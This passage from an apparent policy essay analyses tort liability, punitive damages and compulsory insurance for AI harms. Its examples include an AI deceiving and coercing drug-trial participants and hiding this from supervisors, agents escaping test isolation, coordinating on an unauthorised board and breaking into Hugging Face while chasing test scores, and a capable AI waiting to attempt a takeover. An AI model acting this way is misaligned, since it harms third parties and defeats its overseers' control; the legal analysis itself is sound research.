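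A could also argue that the agent's own decision broke the causal chain between A's work and E's loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects this defence for AI systems that infringe other people's rights. If a developer builds a system with a high risk of infringement and fails to reduce that risk, the infringement is the danger the developer created. The same reasoning seems right for break-ins. A has a better defence if B altered the model or gave the agent far more access than a booking service needs.

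### A "tax" on control

Buterin justifies liability for deployers and developers as a "tax" on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it (his figure is 20%) for purposes that the law sets. B can watch the agent and switch it off, so the law could require B to use that power to prevent break-ins. A developer that had published its weights and could no longer affect what people did with them would have a much smaller obligation.

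*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also ties liability to control, but more narrowly. It describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and assigns liability to whoever controls the layer that failed. B would not become responsible for A's training methods just because a document named B as the owner of the whole system. Buterin's tax could go further by obliging B to stop harm that began with a user's request.

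Either rule gives companies a reason to give up control. *Governing AI Agents* notes the concern that operators could escape liability by not controlling their programs. This troubles Buterin less than it might others, because he fears concentrated power and thinks the most powerful models will probably stay closed anyway. But a company can give up control without sharing anything with the public, for instance by letting an agent run unsupervised for weeks. The tax would have to cover control a company could easily have kept, as well as the control it has.

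### Owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin would also consider holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to secure their systems. Victims who never found out who had built or used the AI could still bring a claim by tracing the attack to the machines it came through.

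Lawyers have argued about this idea since a wave of denial-of-service attacks in 2000, in which an attacker used other people's computers to flood Yahoo!, Amazon and CNN with traffic. *More Is Different* (Heverly, 2020) explains that victims usually cannot identify such attackers or bring them to court, and that the attackers could rarely pay anyway. That leaves the owners of the hijacked computers to sue. C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company, sued after an attack in 2001, alleging that the defendants had carried it out or allowed someone else to. The defendants answered that a hacker had victimised them too, and the case never reached trial, according to TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003).

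The defendants' answer has some force, since an owner can install every update and still be exposed by a flaw nobody knew about. A post from the Oxford Internet Institute compares a gun stolen from a locked safe with one stolen from a counter. On this view, D should pay because it ignored an update for 14 months, but an owner exposed by an unknown flaw should not. If AI agents get better at finding unknown flaws, more owners will be blameless, and the rule will compensate fewer victims.

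Heverly would give owners with a lot of computing and network power a duty to prevent attacks from their systems. Someone with an old phone would have that duty only if the phone played a significant part in the damage, which would happen only when the target was also small. Some victims would not be fully compensated, which he accepts partly because it encourages them to improve their own defences. Size is a poorer guide to who should have this duty when AI agents break into systems. Flooding a website takes a lot of computing power, but D's one server was enough to reach the hotel chain because it had the right connection.

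D could also argue that the agent would have found another badly secured server. If many were available, D's neglect may have made no difference to E, and it would fail the usual test of causation. A court would then have to apply a looser test, such as whether the neglect was a substantial factor in the loss.

Liability for a catastrophe could give D very little incentive to improve its security. Suppose D has $5 million to lose and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an AI will use its server in a catastrophe. Its expected liability is $50 a year, too little to justify paying for better security. A cloud company with thousands of servers and far more money would have a stronger incentive. Small owners would probably respond more to liability for ordinary hijackings, which happen much more often.

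### Dividing the bill

Courts can also divide the damages among several defendants. Suppose a jury awards E $10 million and finds A 40% at fault, B 30%, C 10% and D 20%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so E loses the $800,000 of C's $1 million share that C cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, E can collect the whole $10 million from any one of them, and could do so even from a defendant only 1% at fault. E might choose D if D has the money and is the easiest to sue.

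A defendant who pays the full damages can then recover the other defendants' shares from them. If one defendant is bankrupt, American courts and statutes usually divide its share among the rest in proportion to their fault. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up owing 20% and 80% of the damages.

An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover someone else's liability, can again change who pays. The table shows who bears the $10 million in each situation, in millions of dollars, rounded. Both indemnities apply after D has recovered from the others.

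| Situation | Developer A | Deployer B | User C | Server owner D | Hotel chain E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| E collects everything from D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| D recovers from the others | 4.36 | 3.27 | 0.20 | 2.18 | 0 |
| B has indemnified A | 0 | 7.62 | 0.20 | 2.18 | 0 |
| A has indemnified B | 7.62 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.18 | 0 |

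Under Docker's terms, as in B's promise to A, the customer protects the supplier. The law firm HHQ recommends a compromise in which the supplier indemnifies the deployer only when the agent acts outside its permitted bounds. A break-in would probably qualify, though A might argue that asking for rooms in a full hotel made one more likely.

These promises do not bind E, which never signed them. If B went bankrupt, A would still have to pay its share to E or D. But as long as B can pay, its indemnity leaves A with less reason to make the model safer. If B knew enough about the model to judge the risk, it could demand a lower price or better testing in return.

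Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain share of fault, often 50% or 51%. Nobody in the hotel case reaches that level, so E would again lose $800,000. The outcome could then depend on whether fault assigned to the agent itself counts toward the deployer's share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold and made it liable for the full damages. If courts treated agents as employees, they could add an agent's share of fault to its deployer's in the same way.

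Jurors who cannot assign fault to an AI system may shift some of it to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Often the participants had increased everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would explain. Real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and discuss the case with each other, so they might decide differently.

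The researchers suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help E if jurors shifted blame to C, because E could collect C's share from B. It would help E less if jurors blamed E for its own poor security, because courts subtract the victim's share from the damages.

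## Punitive damages for near misses

Suppose a developer deploys a system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the other 99% of the expected harm. Insurance would not add much. Weil said in Filan's April 2024 interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts to award damages.

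The Future of Life Institute's model bill makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but the institute itself warns that a single failure could cause more damage than any insurer could cover. Weil and the economist Robin Hanson would make the developer pay punitive damages earlier, after a near miss. The near miss must still harm someone, because a person who has lost nothing usually has no legal claim.

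### Hanson's formula

*Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) describes "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Because this requires a long chain of unusual events, Hanson expects many incomplete versions, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, for every complete one. A company that had to pay heavily for the incomplete versions would also work harder to prevent the complete one.

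He would set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above one. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, stole other people's property, and was negligently monitored by its owner. Hanson leaves M and F for lawmakers to choose. If F were 6 and M negligible, a $10 million harm that involved three conditions would cost the company $2.16 billion.

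Liability would be strict, and companies would have to carry insurance. Hanson is less worried than many about an imminent AI disaster, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large. His formula doesn't require an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

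Hanson also wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts the formula would do so, because an AI can be somewhat deceptive or partly self-improving, and a judge or jury would have to decide whether that counts. In the example above, a jury would award $360 million if it found only two conditions met, and about $13 billion if it found four. Weil also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight.

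### Weil's calculation

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) ties the penalty to the expected harm from the catastrophe. In its main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has difficulty finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

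Compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation. A company that expected to pay this much would have a reason to consider the risk of catastrophe before deployment.

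Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one claimant's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

In this formula, N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected its conduct to cause. EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm, so people whose injuries are more closely related to the catastrophe receive more. In the clinical trial, everyone's injury has the same cause, so EP equals EA and each participant receives a hundredth of the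 $2 billion.

Weil's scheme differs from Hanson's mainly in that the jury has to put a figure on the danger itself. Hanson's jury counts features of the incident, which is easier, but the total may bear little relation to the danger. Filan suggested a compromise, a simple rule designed to produce roughly the same results as Weil's formula. Weil replied that a legislature could enact such a rule, but that nobody yet knew enough to design it.

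### When a near miss is unlikely

The $20 million figure is right only if the company could be sure that its system would injure those 100 people and that they would all win in court. Suppose the chance of this at deployment was only 10%. A $2 billion penalty would add only $200 million to the company's expected costs. To make the company take the full $2 billion into account, the court must divide that amount by the chance of a near miss and award $20 billion, or $200 million to each participant.

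Weil's formula does this if courts use his definition of CT, the expected compensable harm. With a 10% chance of $10 million in injuries, CT is $1 million and each participant's share is $200 million. But he also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would make it $10 million here and eliminate the correction.

The table shows what the company would expect to pay, ignoring compensatory damages.

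| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Expected payment if the award stays at $2 billion | Expected payment under the needed award if the company has $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $20 million | $100 million |

The same problem arises when some victims never sue. If only half of the participants were likely to sue, the award to each would have to double again. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have long argued for this kind of correction when wrongdoers often escape liability. Weil's definition of CT doesn't include this correction, because CT covers all the compensable harm a company should expect, whether or not the victims sue.

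The last column shows that the original difficulty returns when near misses are rare. The rarer they are, the larger the award must be, and eventually the company cannot pay it. If the company has $10 billion to lose and the expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, this happens once the chance of a near miss falls below 20%.

For very large catastrophes, the award can exceed that limit even when a near miss is certain. Weil also considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion, eight times the $10 billion or so that he says is the most current insurance policies cover. Under current American law, damages for the same risk might be zero, because in almost every state a lawsuit over a death does not cover the value of the victim's life to the victim, and a quick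 extinction would leave no relatives to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that courts would apply this logic literally, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Malice and the single-digit ratio

American claimants can usually win punitive damages only if they prove malice or recklessness. In a 2026 case against Meta and Google, a jury awarded a claimant known as K. G. M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The American Enterprise explains that the punitive award required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The company in Weil's example presumably believed that its system would recruit people honestly. Even if it was careless, the participants would probably receive no punitive damages under current law.

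The size of the award is another obstacle. Punitive damages of $20 million would be 200 times the $100,000 in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation (Sharkey 2003, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*). The Court also said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. At 9 to 1, the 100 participants would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, only 4.5% of the $2 billion that Weil wants the company to pay.

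The Court has sometimes allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions had it succeeded. That is close to a near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that only potential harm to the claimant counts. Nearly all of Weil's $1 trillion would fall on people outside the case, so this ruling seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio.

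A statute could remove some of these obstacles, though probably not the one that *Philip Morris* created. State legislatures can drop the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a clear law would also partly address the Supreme Court's concern that defendants should have fair notice of a penalty. He does not expect courts to make the change, since they have ignored similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell. Legislation would also be difficult, because legislatures nearly always limit liability when they change tort law. Weil expected the prospects to improve once politicians were considering bans or pauses, because a duty to pay for risk looks moderate by comparison. The Sanders–Casar bill may have created those conditions.

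### Estimating a catastrophe in court

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that courts would improvise their estimates of catastrophic risk and that the estimates would vary widely. Developers would learn little from them about which dangers to reduce, and might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Trout would rather have developers pay the government a fee in advance, based partly on a survey of experts.

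Weil suggests that specialists could test the model for specific ways it might cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that it would do it if it could. They would multiply these two probabilities by the size of the harm, then add the results. The total is a minimum for N, because the testers will have missed some of the dangers. Each side would bring its own experts, as in other technical trials.

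Weil's argument that a jury can learn from how a system failed is in some tension with his formula, in which N is the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before deployment. He says that testers may use the accident to choose which routes to examine, but must not raise their probability estimates because of it. In the interview he takes a middle position, that the failure can reveal what the company should have known. Jurors may find that distinction hard to apply. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi have argued that jurors set punitive damages badly because an accident looks more predictable once it has happened, though Lempert disputes their case in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

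Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks the incentives will still work if awards are about right on average. That is true only if the company can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and half of juries would award nothing and the other half $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $10 billion expects to pay only $5 billion.

His better reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. A regulator that requires a six-month delay has also judged that the risk justifies the delay, even if it never publishes a number. But the regulator doesn't have to convert its judgment into a sum that one company must pay, and a rough estimate is more useful for deciding whether to require a test than for choosing between damages of $200 million and $20 billion.

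### Hidden warnings and sudden disasters

Weil acknowledges that a company can also reduce its liability by preventing near misses without making catastrophes less likely. For example, it might train a system to stop telling the small lies that people catch, but leave it just as likely to deceive them when much more is at stake.

In theory, his formula removes the reward for reducing near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. If a company cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, the award rises tenfold and the expected payment stays the same. But a company with $10 billion can pay at most that amount, so its expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million. If it eliminates near misses, it pays nothing. The terms EP and EA do not solve this problem, because they only affect how the claimants share N.

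Near misses may also be rare without anyone suppressing them. Filan worries that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. An AI able to plan a takeover could wait until it was likely to succeed. Weil replies that waiting is also risky, since developers might retrain the system and change its goals, so some systems would act too early and fail. Others, like the one that recruited patients, might care only about a narrow task and not mind being caught afterwards.

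Weil adds that the scheme doesn't need many near misses, or even any, as long as companies expect them. If the threat of punitive damages works perfectly, no company ever has to pay them. But a company that thinks its system will either work or fail completely doesn't expect near misses, and he agrees that other policies would have to deal with that case.

### Who should receive the money

Each participant in the clinical trial would receive $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury. Awards that large might tempt people to expose themselves to harm. In 2024, Hanson added to his post that much of the money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. Weil would send part of it to an AI safety fund.

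Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, had already proposed something similar for punitive damages in general. She observed that juries often use them to charge a company for harm to many people, but give all the money to the one who sued. She would separate punishment from "societal damages", which compensate people the defendant harmed who are not in court. When she wrote in 2003, eight states sent a share of punitive damages to public funds. She takes Iowa's law as a model where the other victims are identifiable, and would set up specialised funds where the harm is spread more widely. In *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (2021), she describes how legislatures, courts or settling parties can create such funds.

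Her way of distributing the money suits Weil's scheme better than her reason for collecting it. Societal damages compensate for losses that a defendant has actually caused, so they cannot justify a penalty for a catastrophe that never happened. The case for Weil's penalty therefore rests on deterrence alone. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* treats damages awarded purely for deterrence as windfalls, which the law may safely take from the claimant.

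Sending punitive damages to a fund makes private settlements more attractive. Suppose each participant could keep a quarter of the punitive damages. Winning at trial would bring the participant $5.1 million and cost the company $20.1 million, so both would gain from settling for $8 million, and the fund would get nothing. Sharkey lists collusive settlements among the problems her proposal has to overcome. A legislature could require a judge to approve settlements, or let the state bring the case itself. SB 1047 took the second approach and allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety. However, its $10 million maximum for a first breach involving a model at the threshold was far below Weil's figures.

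### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

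Hugging Face is the obvious claimant and could seek the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. American negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses, so Hugging Face's case would be stronger if the agents had damaged data or equipment. Its users could sue only if they could show that the attack harmed them too. Hugging Face may also be reluctant to sue. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, is buying the company for $12.93 billion.

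Causation would be easier to prove than in most AI cases, because OpenAI itself has linked the attack to its agents. A jury could also reasonably infer carelessness, because the agents were supposed to be isolated, yet hundreds of them worked together to attack an outside company, and OpenAI identified them only after the victim had gone public. Recklessness would be harder to prove. Hugging Face would need evidence, probably from OpenAI's internal records, that the company knew its barriers were weak and ran the test anyway.

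Under Hanson's formula, the agents clearly met two of the eight conditions, since they acted as agents and could do a wide range of tasks. Lawyers could argue about whether they met at least three more: negligent monitoring, deception and theft. If the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million (an invented figure) and F were again 6, damages would be $180 million with two conditions met and about $39 billion with five.

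Damages under Weil's formula would depend on what else the agents might have done. METR concluded that they seemed mainly focused on how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI could argue that such a narrow aim was never likely to lead to a catastrophe. Weil argues that a developer making such a defence must show it had good reason to be confident of this beforehand, which is difficult for a company that didn't notice its agents had escaped their isolation.

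Even so, the jury would need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Investigators could repeat the test many times and count how often agents break out to help estimate the chance of a near miss, but they could not measure the chance of a catastrophe this way. If that chance was one in a million, and the catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion, Weil's punitive damages would be $1 million, less than the invented repair bill. If it was one in a thousand, they would be $1 billion. Each side could find an expert to defend its preferred number, and the jury could not tell from a single break-in which was closer to the truth.

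## Compulsory insurance and caps on liability

Damages after a near miss deter a developer only up to the sum it can pay, and they usually come years after it released a model. Supporters of compulsory insurance hope it would fix both problems. Before deploying a dangerous model, a developer would have to show that somebody could pay for any harm the model caused, and it would start paying for the risk on the day of release.

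### Cover that rises with capability

Suppose a law requires $100 million of cover for an ordinary chatbot and $10 billion for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Testers discover that a new model has this ability, so its developer asks for a $10 billion policy from insurers, who examine the model and quote a price. If the price is too high, the developer can add safeguards and ask again, or persuade its investors to put up $10 billion of spare capital. If it can do neither, it is not allowed to deploy the model. Weil, who proposed this approach, accepts that it is partly regulation but thinks liability remains central, because the company pays for the risk of harm and stays free to choose its own precautions.

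Weil's proposal may involve more regulation than he implies. Somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous, test models for them and set the amount of insurance required. Weil would have legislatures impose the requirement, but he doesn't say who would do the testing. Developers that tested their own models would save money if they reported no dangerous abilities, so a public body, or testers it approves, seems the most likely choice. Whoever sets the required amount could block a model by demanding more cover than any insurer sells.

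Nuclear regulators already require more insurance for more dangerous reactors. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires $2.5 million of cover for some reactors that produce between one and ten megawatts of heat, and $500 million plus a share in an industry pool for large power stations. Setting these requirements is easier than it would be for AI, because a reactor's output is easy to measure and rarely changes. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, which becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve.

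A requirement that applies only at deployment would also miss accidents during testing. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by the sum it would have to pay. It then adds a loading for its running costs and for the return its investors want. If p is the yearly chance of a full claim, C the covered sum and L the loading as a share of the expected loss, then

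Premium = p × C × (1 + L)

An insurer that puts the annual chance of a claim at 0.1% and adds a 50% loading would charge $15 million a year for $10 billion of cover. An insurer that puts the chance at 1%, with the same loading, would charge $150 million. There is no record of AI catastrophes that could show which estimate is right.

Even the higher premium, $150 million, might not change a large developer's plans. It would be less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

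The formula probably understates the price of cover for rare, enormous losses. The insurer must have $10 billion available in the year of the claim, and investors expect a return for putting that money at risk. If the insurer had to set aside the whole sum and investors wanted 8% a year more than safe bonds pay, the capital alone would cost $800 million a year. The last column of the table adds this charge to the expected loss.

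| Yearly chance of a $10 billion claim | Expected loss | Premium with a 50% loading | Premium with an 8% charge on $10 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1M | $1.5M | $801M |
| 0.1% | $10M | $15M | $810M |
| 1% | $100M | $150M | $900M |

The larger the share of the premium that pays for capital, the less a developer saves by reducing its risk. When capital makes up most of the premium, a developer that cuts its risk from 1% to 0.1% saves only 10%. Insurers can use the same capital to back several unrelated risks, such as AI accidents and hurricanes, so real premiums would probably fall between the last two columns.

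Competition among insurers is another problem, because a developer will choose the cheapest quote, which may well come from the insurer that has most underestimated the danger. The mandate could then replace an overconfident developer's judgment with an overconfident insurer's. The insurer at least has its own money at stake, but it can go bankrupt, as the developer can.

Car insurers can estimate risk more precisely because they have records of millions of accidents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that AI insurers have little loss history and a technology that keeps changing. They partly make up for this with tests. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, says that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an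 audit. Testers will probably notice a harmful answer that a chatbot gives once in 1,000 conversations, but they are much less likely to notice a one-in-a-million route to catastrophe.

Insurers also need claims to be largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, so it pays $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once every 500 years. If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve.

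Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

### What insurers sell

The large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, introduced in 2025, applies to nearly any use or development of AI. Berkley wrote it for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of other people's money (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

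Most American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which published three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover injury, property damage or harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the resulting gas poisoned the customer, a policy with the broadest exclusion would not pay for the injuries.

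By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. This number overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and nobody yet knows how many policies contain one. AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* quotes the company as having "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested.

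Many businesses have AI cover without asking for it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they exclude AI. Marsh's objection is to be expected because it represents insurance buyers, but its threat gives insurers a commercial reason not to exclude AI.

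Specialist policies are small compared with the dangers. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but the published limits support his claim.

These policies can also exclude the failures that worry people most. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. A model that unexpectedly breaks into another company's servers might fall outside both kinds. Cyber insurance might pay for the break-in but usually excludes physical injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so it would be of little use if the attack shut down a hospital and patients died.

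AI companies' own cover is also limited. OpenAI had up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), though sources disputed the figure. Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. If an insurance mandate accepted captives, a developer could meet it without convincing any outsider that its model was safe.

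When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned that a catastrophe might cause losses that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. The warning matches what the specialist insurers say, although companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, as an expert on share offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

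The blogger Peter McCluskey would require the most ambitious AI developers worldwide to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. The lower figure is 200 times Munich Re's limit, so for now developers could meet the requirement only with their own or their investors' capital, and those without enough would have to stop.

McCluskey thinks the most likely result of the plan, at 55%, is a leaky ban, in which start-ups design dangerous systems that fall outside the legal definition. He gives a 10% chance to the outcome he wants. In that outcome, insurers would at first ask for more than $10 billion per policy, then sell several for $3 billion about 18 months later, once developers had made their systems safer. Some countries might also license insurers that could never pay claims. He still considers the requirement worthwhile because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is valuable.

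### The nuclear bargain

American nuclear power companies faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance but caps their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law works.

The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever site had the accident. This adds up to about $15 billion of cover, for a total of $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion if owners must also pay a 5% surcharge. Owners aren't liable for anything above that limit. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for the rest, and the act doesn't specify a source of funding.

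The act protects the reactor owner from claims above the limit, but victims get only a promise that Congress will consider helping them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, therefore overstates the victims' protection when it describes the government as the third layer of insurance.

The act makes it easier for victims to claim up to the limit. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Very large claims could take longer to pay, because no reactor owes more than $24.7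 million a year towards the second layer and collecting all of it would take more than six years.

No American reactor accident has used up the first layer, so the pool and Congress's promise remain untested. An accident like the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation at once, might test both. Fukushima has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

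Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act already covers those losses. Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI too, but no similar scheme covers AI losses, so these exclusions would leave a gap.

### Should AI developers have a cap?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Frontier developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only parties victims could sue. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter regulation, because they would lose money on accidents.

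If only one company could be sued, insurers would cover that company for the whole risk, and courts would not have to divide the damages among a developer, a deployer and the owner of a hijacked server. But a deployer that nobody could sue would have less reason to restrict its agents.

Weil thinks the nuclear scheme is wrong for AI. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, and regulators can order them to do it. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap transfers that risk to the public. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* also warns that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

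How much a cap weakens deterrence depends on the developer's wealth. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $500 million. Without a cap, a developer rich enough to pay the full damages would save the same amount in expected liability, so it would take the precaution. With a cap of $15.5 billion, it would save only about $39 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would not take it.

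Even without a cap, the precaution would save a developer with $10 billion to lose only $25 million, because bankruptcy limits what it would have to pay. If the developer had to carry insurance up to $15.5 billion, and its premium followed the risk closely, the saving would be about $39 million. The nuclear scheme's insurance requirement would therefore strengthen the incentives of poorer developers, while its cap would weaken those of the richest. A legislature could get most of the benefit by requiring the insurance without the cap.

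Supporters of a cap usually argue that an industry could not start without one. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits on liability crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power. Frontier AI has had much less trouble attracting money. By October 2025, OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors without a cap.

An industry pool would work differently for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five developers replaced the 95 reactors, each would have to promise $3 billion to provide the same $15 billion. A developer that caused a $15.5 billion accident would pay $3 billion of the second layer, and its four rivals would pay the other $12 billion. With that much at stake, developers would want to inspect each other's safety measures. But unless they had the right to do so and to charge a careless member more, the pool would mostly let that member pass its costs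 on to the others.

### The state as insurer of last resort

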